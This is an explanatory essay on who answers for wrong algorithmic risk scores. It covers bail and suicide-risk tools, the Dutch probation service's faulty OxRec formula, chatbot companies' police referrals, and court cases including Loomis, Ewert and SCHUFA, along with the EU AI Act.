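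In their earlier experiment, with 554 participants, Green and Chen found that people applied the extra caution unequally. Participants could see the defendant's race and the tool's prediction, and when they departed from the prediction, they were 36.4 per cent more likely to go above it for Black defendants than for white ones. A tool can therefore give two people the same score and still lead to unequal decisions, because users are more cautious about some people than others.

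The participants were all members of the public working online for a few dollars, and their decisions sent no one to jail. Green and Chen reasonably argue that judges show many of the same biases, but the effect on bail was small even in the experiment. The Dane County trial found no overall rise in cash bail when a real judge saw the scores. The experiments are good evidence that a score can change people's priorities as well as their predictions, but weaker evidence that it makes courts noticeably harsher.

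### Tarasoff and the fear of letting a patient go

Mental health professionals have a particular legal reason to fear missing a dangerous patient. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain him, but they let him go, and nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. Poddar killed her, and her parents sued. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist who knows, or by professional standards should know, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Many other American states later adopted similar duties, although some only permit a warning.

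In the model, the ruling increased *L*, what the therapist stands to lose if a patient she released harms someone. It didn't require her to admit every patient who worried her, since a warning or a call to the police might be enough. But a clinician who fears a malpractice suit may do more than the law requires and admit a patient mainly to avoid blame if something goes wrong after discharge, a practice called *defensive admission*. A patient she detains needlessly can also complain or sue, but he can't point to a tragedy she should have prevented.

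It is hard to tell how common defensive admission is, because a doctor who admits a patient out of fear will record the same concerns as one who believes the patient is in danger. Not all the evidence points towards excessive caution. In England, staff had rated most of the mental health patients who later died by suicide as low or no risk. A shortage of beds can also push a doctor towards sending people home, because she may have to spend hours looking for a place, which increases *D*.

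A high-risk score leaves a written warning that a lawyer or a grieving parent could later find. Albright quotes a school therapist who was uneasy about contradicting software that rated a pupil high risk: "you're just going to let them go?" The remark shows how a flag could influence someone who doesn't believe it, because ignoring it might look negligent afterwards. But it is one person's comment, and it doesn't show what therapists do when the flag appears.

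The therapist's dilemma also depends on how the software words its warning. In the earlier example of a suicide model, a flag meant only about a 1 per cent chance of death within the year. That is below even the most cautious cut-off in the table above, 2.5 per cent, so a therapist who knew the figure could talk to the pupil, make a safety plan and send him home with a clear conscience. If the software displays only the words "high risk", the therapist can't see that figure, and the same decision looks reckless.

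### What precaution costs patients

Cautious doctors may assume that an unnecessary hospital stay does little harm beyond a few lost days. In *A Danger to Self and Others* (2025), Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy tested what happens to people after an involuntary admission in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh. They cite an estimate of 1.2 million such admissions a year in the United States. In an emergency department, a physician decides whether mental illness makes the person a clear and present danger to himself or others.

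Doctors admit the people who seem most unwell, so comparing admitted patients with those sent home would be misleading. Emanuel and colleagues instead compared the patients of strict and lenient physicians, because which physician a patient sees is close to random. Kleinberg and colleagues used a similar method with judges in New York, who are also assigned to cases almost at random.

This comparison shows the effect only for people whom some physicians would admit and others wouldn't. According to MindSite News' *In Pittsburgh, Involuntary Psych Hospitalizations Do More Harm Than Good*, they made up about 40 per cent of the people admitted involuntarily in the county. The data covered evaluations of adults under 65 from June 2014 to the end of 2023.

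Psychiatry at the Margins' *Groundbreaking Analysis Upends Our Understanding of Psychiatric Holds* reports that, for these patients, admission significantly increased both deaths by suicide or overdose and criminal charges in the following months. These are the outcomes admission was meant to prevent. The simple model leaves out this possibility because it assumes that detention removes the danger. If the chance of harm after an admission is *q*, then admission reduces the risk by *p* − *q*, and the doctor should compare (*p* − *q*) × *L* with *D*. If *q* is greater than *p*, admission does more harm than good however serious the feared event is. This would be true of a patient with a 5 per cent risk at home and a 6 per cent risk after a hospital stay.

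A doctor who thinks mainly about blame may admit a patient even when there is evidence that admission is harmful. If she sends him home and he dies the next day, people will ask why she let him go. If she admits him and he dies two months after leaving hospital, they may conclude that he was very ill and that she was right to worry.

The study does not cover the clearest cases, in which nearly every doctor would admit the patient and admission may well save lives. Its findings also depend on the assumption that strict and lenient physicians differ only in whom they admit and not, for example, in how well they treat the people they send home. It covers only one county, where the hospitals and the care after discharge may differ from those elsewhere. But a score or a fear of blame is most likely to change the decision in judgement-call cases, which the study does cover, so it is a serious warning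 against treating admission as the safe option.

The county had good reason to take the result seriously, since Welle is the chief data scientist at its human services department. Allegheny County DHS (2025) accepted that the current system doesn't always produce the intended outcomes and called for investment in new models of care. None of the hospital admissions in the study depended on a risk score, so the study measures the harm from caution in general. If software made doctors more cautious about the same kind of patient, it would presumably add to that harm.

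### Chatbot companies and the police

Companies that run chatbots now face a similar decision when a user writes about violence. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, uses automated systems to flag worrying conversations, which staff then review. Financial Express' *The chatbot killer* describes how about a dozen employees examined the messages of Jesse Van Rootselaar, an 18-year-old Canadian who had written about gun violence over several days in June 2025. Some wanted to alert the police. The company banned the account but did not report the user to police, because it saw no "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others". On 10 February 2026, eight people died in a shooting at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and police named Van Rootselaar as the suspect.

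Until then, OpenAI had deliberately set a high threshold for contacting the police. Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, relaying a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that the company typically referred about 15 to 30 cases a year, though its investigators wanted to report many more. Its lawyers stressed users' privacy, and the company pointed to the distress that unannounced police visits may cause young people and their families. In another case, a Texas teenager used ChatGPT to act out detailed fantasies of shooting his classmates. OpenAI decided not to contact the police, and he had committed no violence that its employees knew of.

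After the shooting, OpenAI faced much more serious consequences for missing a danger. Canada's justice minister threatened legislation, the victims' families filed seven lawsuits, and in September 2026 British Columbia sued the company for failing to warn the police, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). OpenAI had already changed its rules. BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure* reports that the company told the Canadian government in a letter that it would now report the same account. Its reviewers can treat a threat as serious even if the user doesn't mention a target, a method or a time.

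The number of reports then seems to have risen sharply. OpenAI said in October that it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). That would be about 800 a year, at least 25 times the earlier rate. The figure comes from the company and has no breakdown, so some of the increase could reflect more users, better detection or a different way of counting. But the incentive model would predict such an increase after a disaster that made staying silent much more damaging for the company.

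The old threshold may have been too high, so the new one isn't necessarily too low. A police visit is also much less of a burden on a user than a month in hospital, so a smaller risk can justify it. To judge the new rules, outsiders would need to know how many of the 200 referrals led the police to a real danger and what happened to the other people they visited, but OpenAI's announcement includes neither.

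## Who answers when a score is wrong

The families in Tumbler Ridge could sue a company whose staff had read the messages and decided not to call the police. Someone harmed by a wrong risk score is usually in a weaker position, because one organisation designed the formula, another may have programmed it, an officer or doctor used the result, and a judge may have made the final decision. Critics fear an *accountability gap*, in which nobody can make any person or body explain a harmful assessment, correct it or pay compensation for it. An agency can do one of these things without the others, such as repairing its software for future cases but paying nothing to the people the old version harmed.

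### One wrong rating, from Oxford to the courtroom

Suppose a Dutch suspect has never been in detention. OxRec's published formula would put his chance of reoffending at 47 per cent, which counts as medium risk. The Dutch program, with its swapped formulas, puts it at 53 per cent, which counts as high. The probation officer accepts the category, and the court bans the suspect from part of his home town. The case is invented, but the six-point difference is about the average size of the program's overestimates.

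The Oxford researchers who developed the tool can explain its weights, because they published them. They didn't write the faulty program, but they tested the tool on Dutch records before the probation service adopted it. By then, according to *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, eleven of the thirteen items differed slightly in meaning from the Swedish originals. In Sweden, a person counted as employed if he did at least four hours of paid work a month, whereas the Dutch version also counts voluntary work and looking after children. The researchers wrote that such changes might have made the Dutch predictions worse, but neither they nor the probation service retrained the formula.

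The probation service wrote the program, so it could correct it, and it began doing so after the inspectorate's warning in July 2025. But the service consists of three separate organisations, and the inspectorate found no single person or body in charge of the risk tools. Nobody was responsible for checking the formula for errors. Knowledge of the tools was scattered, staff advised on maintenance as questions came up, and the three boards made the final decisions. EU data protection law required a formal assessment of each tool's privacy risks, but the service had assessed its advisory work as a whole, in a document that did not mention algorithms.

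The officer can explain her own rating but not the 53 per cent, because the software never showed her the weights. The judge can explain the sentence, and a higher court can change it. According to the Dutch government's algorithm register on Overheid.nl, the suspect also receives the report, including the OxRec result, so he could dispute the figure at the hearing. But until the inspectorate examined the program, neither he nor his lawyer could have known that the calculation was faulty.

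To win compensation, he would have to show that the service was at fault and that its fault probably led to the ban. The inspectorate's findings would help him show fault, but showing that it led to the ban is much harder. In the news agency ANP's *Slachtofferhulp over kritiek op reclassering*, a spokeswoman for the Dutch judiciary's council says that judges weigh all the facts and that probation advice is certainly not the only basis for a sentence. Many of the errors therefore probably changed nothing, but it is also difficult for anyone to prove that an error changed his own sentence.

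State Secretary Van Bruggen's answers to parliament show the same difficulty. In the Tweede Kamer's record of written questions and answers, *Aanhangsel van de Handelingen* (2026), an MP asked whether the government knew of anyone whom the courts had demonstrably punished too harshly because of an algorithm, and Van Bruggen answered no. But in her answer to another MP, published by the Tweede Kamer, she maintains that nobody can establish whether the errors changed any advice. If she is right, the lack of known cases is not evidence that nobody was punished too harshly.

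### Nobody to blame, or the wrong person

Two theories of responsibility predict different failures in cases like this. The philosopher Andreas Matthias set out one of them in *The responsibility gap* (2004). People normally blame someone for harm only if she could have foreseen and controlled what caused it. A machine that keeps learning after its release can change the rules it follows, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what it will do. Matthias argues that if it then harms someone, there may be nobody it is fair to blame, and that society must either give up such machines or accept this gap in responsibility.

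The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worries that blame will fall on the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The operator takes the blame, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A control-room light showed that a valve had received the signal to close, but the valve was stuck open. Much of the blame still fell on the operators.

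Matthias writes about who deserves blame and Elish about who receives it, so both can be right about the same accident. If no one clearly deserves the blame, the public may be more likely to blame the person closest to the accident.

Matthias's theory fits OxRec badly. The inspectorate and the probation service agree that OxRec does not learn while in use, and a simple test would have exposed the swapped formulas. Somebody could have foreseen and prevented the error, but the service had not made that anyone's duty, which was a failure of management. The theory is more relevant to a hospital program that keeps retraining itself on new records, although even there a manager decides whether to switch it on and how often to check it.

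Elish's theory comes closer to fitting the Dutch case, because officers had to take responsibility for ratings that drew on a percentage they couldn't inspect. But there is little sign that anyone made them scapegoats. Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beslisnota beleidsreactie rapport Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (2026), an official's advice to the state secretary, says that OxRec must work responsibly so that officers don't have to answer for using it. The officers' judgement protected the system in a different way. Because a human had always made the final assessment, the government could say that nobody could trace the error's effect.

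In the survey experiments on drunk driving, people blamed a judge no less when she followed an algorithm. This only partly supports Elish's argument, because a judge who is free to reject the advice has real control over the decision, so blaming her may be fair.

### A defendant, a bereaved mother and a prisoner

Eric Loomis tried to challenge a score whose formula he could not see. Prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, accused him of driving the car in a drive-by shooting in 2013. He denied taking part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to fleeing from an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The judge cited the assessment as one of his reasons for ruling out probation and sentenced Loomis to six years in prison.

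The company that owned COMPAS treated the formula as a trade secret. Loomis argued that this kept him from checking the accuracy of information used to sentence him, that using statistics about groups denied him an individual sentence, and that the tool should not have used his sex. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three arguments. It reasoned that he could see the scores and check the answers behind them, most of which came from public records or from himself. It also held that a judge may consider a score but may not let it determine whether to imprison someone or for how long, and must give independent reasons for the sentence.

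The court also required reports containing COMPAS scores to warn judges, among other things, that the formula is secret, that the scores describe groups, and that some studies have questioned whether the tool rates minority offenders too high. These warnings give judges reason to be careful, but no guidance on how much to discount a score.

OxRec shows that checking the answers is not enough, because the program could use the wrong formula even if every answer were correct. The inspectorate found the mistake by comparing the program with the published formula, a comparison Loomis could not have made. Katyal (2026), in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, written around 2019, argues that courts too often deny defendants the source code of software used against them. She expects little help from legislators and looks instead to company codes of conduct, impact statements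 and protection for whistleblowers. These measures might expose a defect that a company is hiding, but they would have done less about OxRec, because nobody at the probation service seems to have known of the errors.

In April 2017, Jules Black shot and killed June Rodgers's son Christian in New Jersey, days after a court that used the PSA had released Black, who faced a gun charge. Rodgers sued the foundation behind the PSA under the state's product liability law, which can make a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product without proof that the manufacturer was careless.

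In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), the US Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit held that the PSA was not a "product". The foundation that developed it did not distribute it commercially, and the court saw it as information and recommendations, unlike the physical goods that product liability laws normally cover. Holding people strictly liable for spreading ideas could also conflict with the right to free speech. The decision is not binding precedent, and the court did not decide whether the PSA was well designed. A company that sells its tool could not claim that it lacks commercial distribution, but it could still argue that it sells information.

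The EU's 2024 product liability directive, by contrast, expressly counts software as a product. But the directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, so someone kept in prison because of a wrong score could probably claim only if the imprisonment had damaged their health.

Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving life sentences in Canada for murder and attempted murder, challenged five psychological and actuarial tools, including Static-99, the predecessor of Static-99R, because nobody had shown that they worked for Indigenous prisoners. Canadian law requires the prison service to take all reasonable steps to ensure that the information it uses about prisoners is accurate. In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), a majority of the Supreme Court held that this duty covers test scores. It found that the service had breached the duty because it had known for years about concerns over cultural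 bias but kept using the tools without investigating. Two dissenting judges read the duty more narrowly, as a requirement to keep accurate records.

Ewert won a declaration that the prison service had broken the law, but it gave him neither release nor new scores. The court did not find that his scores were wrong, and his constitutional claims failed partly because he couldn't prove that they were. The ruling is still important because it held the prison service responsible for checking the scores. Ewert needed to show only that the service had not checked them properly, whereas Loomis had to challenge a formula he couldn't see.

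The Dutch service would also struggle to meet a duty like Canada's. One study has tested Static-99R in the Netherlands, on people who were in prison or a care institution between 1995 and 2002, and the service did not commission it. The study measured how well the tool ranked people by risk, but not whether its categories matched their chance of reoffending.

### When a doctor follows the software, or ignores it

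A doctor who relies on a wrong score can face a malpractice claim. The usual test is whether she gave the care that competent colleagues would have given, so a bad outcome does not by itself make her negligent. Price, Gerke and Cohen applied this test to software in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (2019). They conclude that a doctor who provides standard care is generally safe from liability, even if she rejected advice that turns out to have been right. She takes a greater legal risk if she follows advice to depart from standard care and the patient is harmed. The law therefore encourages doctors to use software mainly to confirm what they already planned to do, so patients lose the benefit when its advice is better than standard care. This could change as the software becomes part of standard care, because ignoring it may then count as negligence.

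Jurors may judge liability a little differently. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer gave about 2,000 American adults descriptions of a doctor whose treatment had harmed a patient. Doctors who had accepted the software's advice to give standard care were better protected from liability than those who had rejected it. Doctors who had rejected advice to give unusual care got no similar protection. As with the experiments on judges, people reading a short description may not react like a jury that has sat through a trial.

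For suicide, standard care already differs between countries and institutions. An English doctor who sends a patient home because of a low score is acting against NICE's guidance, and the score would be a poor defence. If she ignores a high score but talks to the patient and writes a safety plan, she is roughly following the guidance. Some American hospitals require staff to respond to every alert. If a clinician at one of them never opens an alert and the patient dies, a lawyer can point to the hospital's own rule. If she reads it, sees the patient and records why she thinks he can go home, she has a much better defence, whatever happens afterwards.

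These rules mainly concern the clinician treating the patient. A hospital can also be negligent in choosing or maintaining a tool, but to prove this, a family would need to know how the tool performed and what the hospital had been told about it. The patient's file seldom contains these facts.

### Europe's ban, and the officer who lifts it

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime solely by profiling, which means automatically evaluating personal characteristics. The Dutch inspectorate considers OxRec a high-risk system, which the law permits under strict conditions, although it notes in *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* that OxRec appears at first sight to fall under the ban. The inspectorate's reason is that a probation officer makes the final assessment and doesn't rely on the profile alone.

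The officer's role therefore determines whether the tool is banned or only regulated. Yet the same inspectorate doubted whether officers' involvement was meaningful enough, given what their training and software encouraged them to do. It didn't say how weak a human assessment would have to become before the ban applied. An agency that wants to keep its tool could easily conclude that any officer's signature is enough to avoid the ban.

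High-risk systems must meet requirements on data, documentation, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy, among others. Proper accuracy tests might well have caught OxRec's errors. But the inspectorate says most of these requirements will not apply to OxRec until 2 August 2030, because it was already in use.

An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 also postponed the duties for listed uses in areas such as education and law enforcement, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that systems already on the market by the new date have to comply only if someone substantially modifies them later, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) gives the same dates.

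The postponement does not change OxRec's deadline, but a probation service that introduces a new tool in 2027 could use it for nearly three years before the duties apply. The inspectorate wants the Dutch service to retrain OxRec regularly. But if the service did so after December 2027, and the change counted as substantial, the rule on modifications could make the duties apply earlier than if it had kept the old Swedish weights.

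### Why one checklist is AI and another isn't

The probation service says OxRec isn't AI because it doesn't keep learning. The inspectorate answers that the AI Act doesn't require continued learning. The Act's criterion is whether a system can *infer*, or work out from its input how to produce an output such as a prediction. The inspectorate considers OxRec to be AI because a statistical program derived its weights from the Swedish prisoners' records, but excludes Static-99R because people devised its rules.

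Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues (2026), in *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?* ("What falls under the AI Act?"), doubt that the line is so clear. OxRec's method, Cox regression, dates from the 1970s, when its inventor used it to study patients' survival. Researchers choose the items and how they combine, and the program calculates only how much each one counts. A neural network can also find by itself that, for example, young men with many convictions form a separate group. On a narrow reading, then, OxRec is ordinary statistics. But its simplicity doesn't settle the question, because computer scientists describe some equally simple methods as machine learning, including one common in spam filters.

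Bijlsma and colleagues also question the exemption for Static-99R. The AI Act excludes systems that follow rules written entirely by people, but this exclusion seems to be aimed at programs such as one that searches a database for everyone who bought a certain product last month. The points on Static-99R come from research into which facts correlate with sexual reoffending. Its developers rounded the points to make a checklist that an evaluator can fill in on paper. The paper version isn't AI, because the definition requires a machine.

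A broad definition of an AI system would bring much of the everyday statistics used in schools, banks and hospitals under the AI Act, while a narrow one would exclude tools that affect people's liberty, even though the legislators listed the prediction of reoffending as high risk. The European Commission reads the definition fairly broadly in its guidelines, but these are not binding, so the EU's Court of Justice will have to decide. The distinction makes little sense for a man whom a probation officer rates "high", because an error in Static-99R can harm him as much as an error in OxRec.

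The distinction does not matter under other laws. The service had a duty to assess privacy risks for both tools and had not met it for either. Discrimination law also already applies to OxRec. The inspectorate concluded that using income and the neighbourhood score in OxRec was unlawful, because the service had not met the conditions for using items that can stand in for ethnicity. Those conditions include showing that the items make the predictions substantially better and that no reasonable alternative exists.

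### A score that counts as the decision

In Germany, a lender refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, the country's best-known credit agency. When the applicant asked how the score had been calculated, SCHUFA explained its general method but kept the weights secret. It tried to avoid responsibility by saying that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

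In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency makes an automated decision under the General Data Protection Regulation when it calculates a score that a lender "draws strongly" on. Otherwise, the court reasoned, the applicant might get no explanation, because the lender didn't have the formula and the agency wouldn't have to explain a decision it hadn't made. If the score counts as a decision, the agency needs a legal basis for making it automatically, and the applicant can demand meaningful information about the logic and contest the result.

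The ruling is based on a score's effect in practice, so an agency can't escape it by adding an employee who nearly always agrees with the score. It is less clear whether OxRec would meet the test. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal almost every time, whereas Dutch officers regularly departed from OxRec, and a judge then made a further decision. But OxRec weighed heavily in the officers' ratings of violent reoffending. Much of the work of police and criminal courts also falls under a separate directive with somewhat different wording. Louisiana's parole rule would easily meet the SCHUFA test if it applied in Europe, because it makes a moderate score enough to refuse a hearing.

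### Poland keeps the weights to itself

A right to an explanation does little good if the agency doesn't reply. Poland's prisons have been introducing a tool called PSORR, short for the Polish for "in-depth system for assessing the risk of reoffending". According to the newspaper Rzeczpospolita, it covers everyone sentenced to at least three months. A prison educator, a psychologist and a security officer each answer questions about the prisoner independently, and the program produces a score from 20 to 100 per cent. The score is used in decisions on work outside the prison, temporary leave and early release.

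In December 2025, the Helsinki Foundation for Human Rights, a Polish organisation, asked the justice minister for the source code, the full list of factors and their weights, and the rates of false positives and false negatives. It also asked for the names and written opinions of the experts the designers had consulted. By autumn 2026 the ministry had supplied none of this. The foundation had filed a complaint in late July about the failure to respond, but the administrative court had not yet set a hearing date. The newspaper Rzeczpospolita asked the ministry for its reasons and got no answer either.

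Monika Gorząch, a defence lawyer, objects that no prisoner can score below 20 per cent, however hard he tries. Paweł Kobes, who studies prison policy at the University of Warsaw, replies that the risk is never zero, because something led the person to prison and life among other prisoners may have made him worse. A minimum of 20 per cent would be right if about 20 in 100 people with the lowest score reoffended, but the ministry has published no such figure. Some prisoners might adapt their behaviour if they knew the weights, but that is hardly a reason to keep the error rates secret.

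The secrecy even makes it hard to tell which law applies. Under the Dutch inspectorate's interpretation, PSORR is probably AI if a program derived its weights from data, but probably not if a committee chose them.

Tomasz Huminiak, a judge who heads the prison division of a court in Opole, points out that the scores don't bind him. He finds the written part of the report more useful because it shows what staff entered. When a man is in prison for not paying child support, Huminiak cares most about the man's prospects of work. When someone has insulted an officer, he would rather know whether the man has learned to control his temper and has apologised. He says PSORR doesn't adjust for such differences. When the program gives a poor prognosis but the prison governor recommends release, Huminiak has to check what data staff entered.

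Defenders of human oversight hope for this kind of judge. Yet, like the court in *Loomis*, he can inspect the answers but not the formula. If the Polish program contained a mistake like OxRec's, he would have no way of finding it.

### Is a human in the process enough?

The critics' strongest claim is that putting a human nominally in charge keeps a system lawful even when nobody answers for its errors. Two cases support this. In Wisconsin, a secret score was acceptable because the judge had discretion, and in the Netherlands, OxRec stayed outside a ban because of the officer's assessment. The more discretion the professional had, the harder it is for a victim to prove that a wrong score caused harm, and the weaker the case against whoever built or bought the tool.

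Lawyers can reply that negligence law, judicial review and inspection already deal with such cases. The inspectorate found OxRec's errors, and the probation service stopped using the tool on the day the report came out. Ewert won without proving that any score was wrong. The applicant in the SCHUFA case overcame the company's argument that its customers were responsible. Van Bruggen's point that nobody can reconstruct a human judgement is also less decisive than it sounds, because civil courts usually decide what probably happened, and they routinely draw conclusions about people's reasoning.

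The reply is convincing about agencies, because a regulator or court can make them explain and correct a tool, though this can take years. OxRec had been wrong for about seven years before anyone outside the service examined the program, and Ewert's prison service had known about the concerns since around 2000. The reply is much weaker on compensation. None of the people in these cases received money for a wrong score, and June Rodgers could not get a trial on whether the tool was defective. American judges are also immune from claims for damages over their rulings, so a victim can't sue the judge, who has the most control over a bail decision.

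The gap is therefore narrower than critics suggest, but it is widest for the people the errors affected. Better records could narrow it. If officers recorded their own rating before seeing the score, a court could see whether they had changed their minds. If the Dutch service has kept the answers its officers entered, it could also run the correct formula on old cases and tell people when their category had been wrong. This wouldn't prove that the error had affected anyone's sentence, but people can't ask a court to look into an error they don't know about. Van Bruggen mentioned no plan to do this in answers to parliament.
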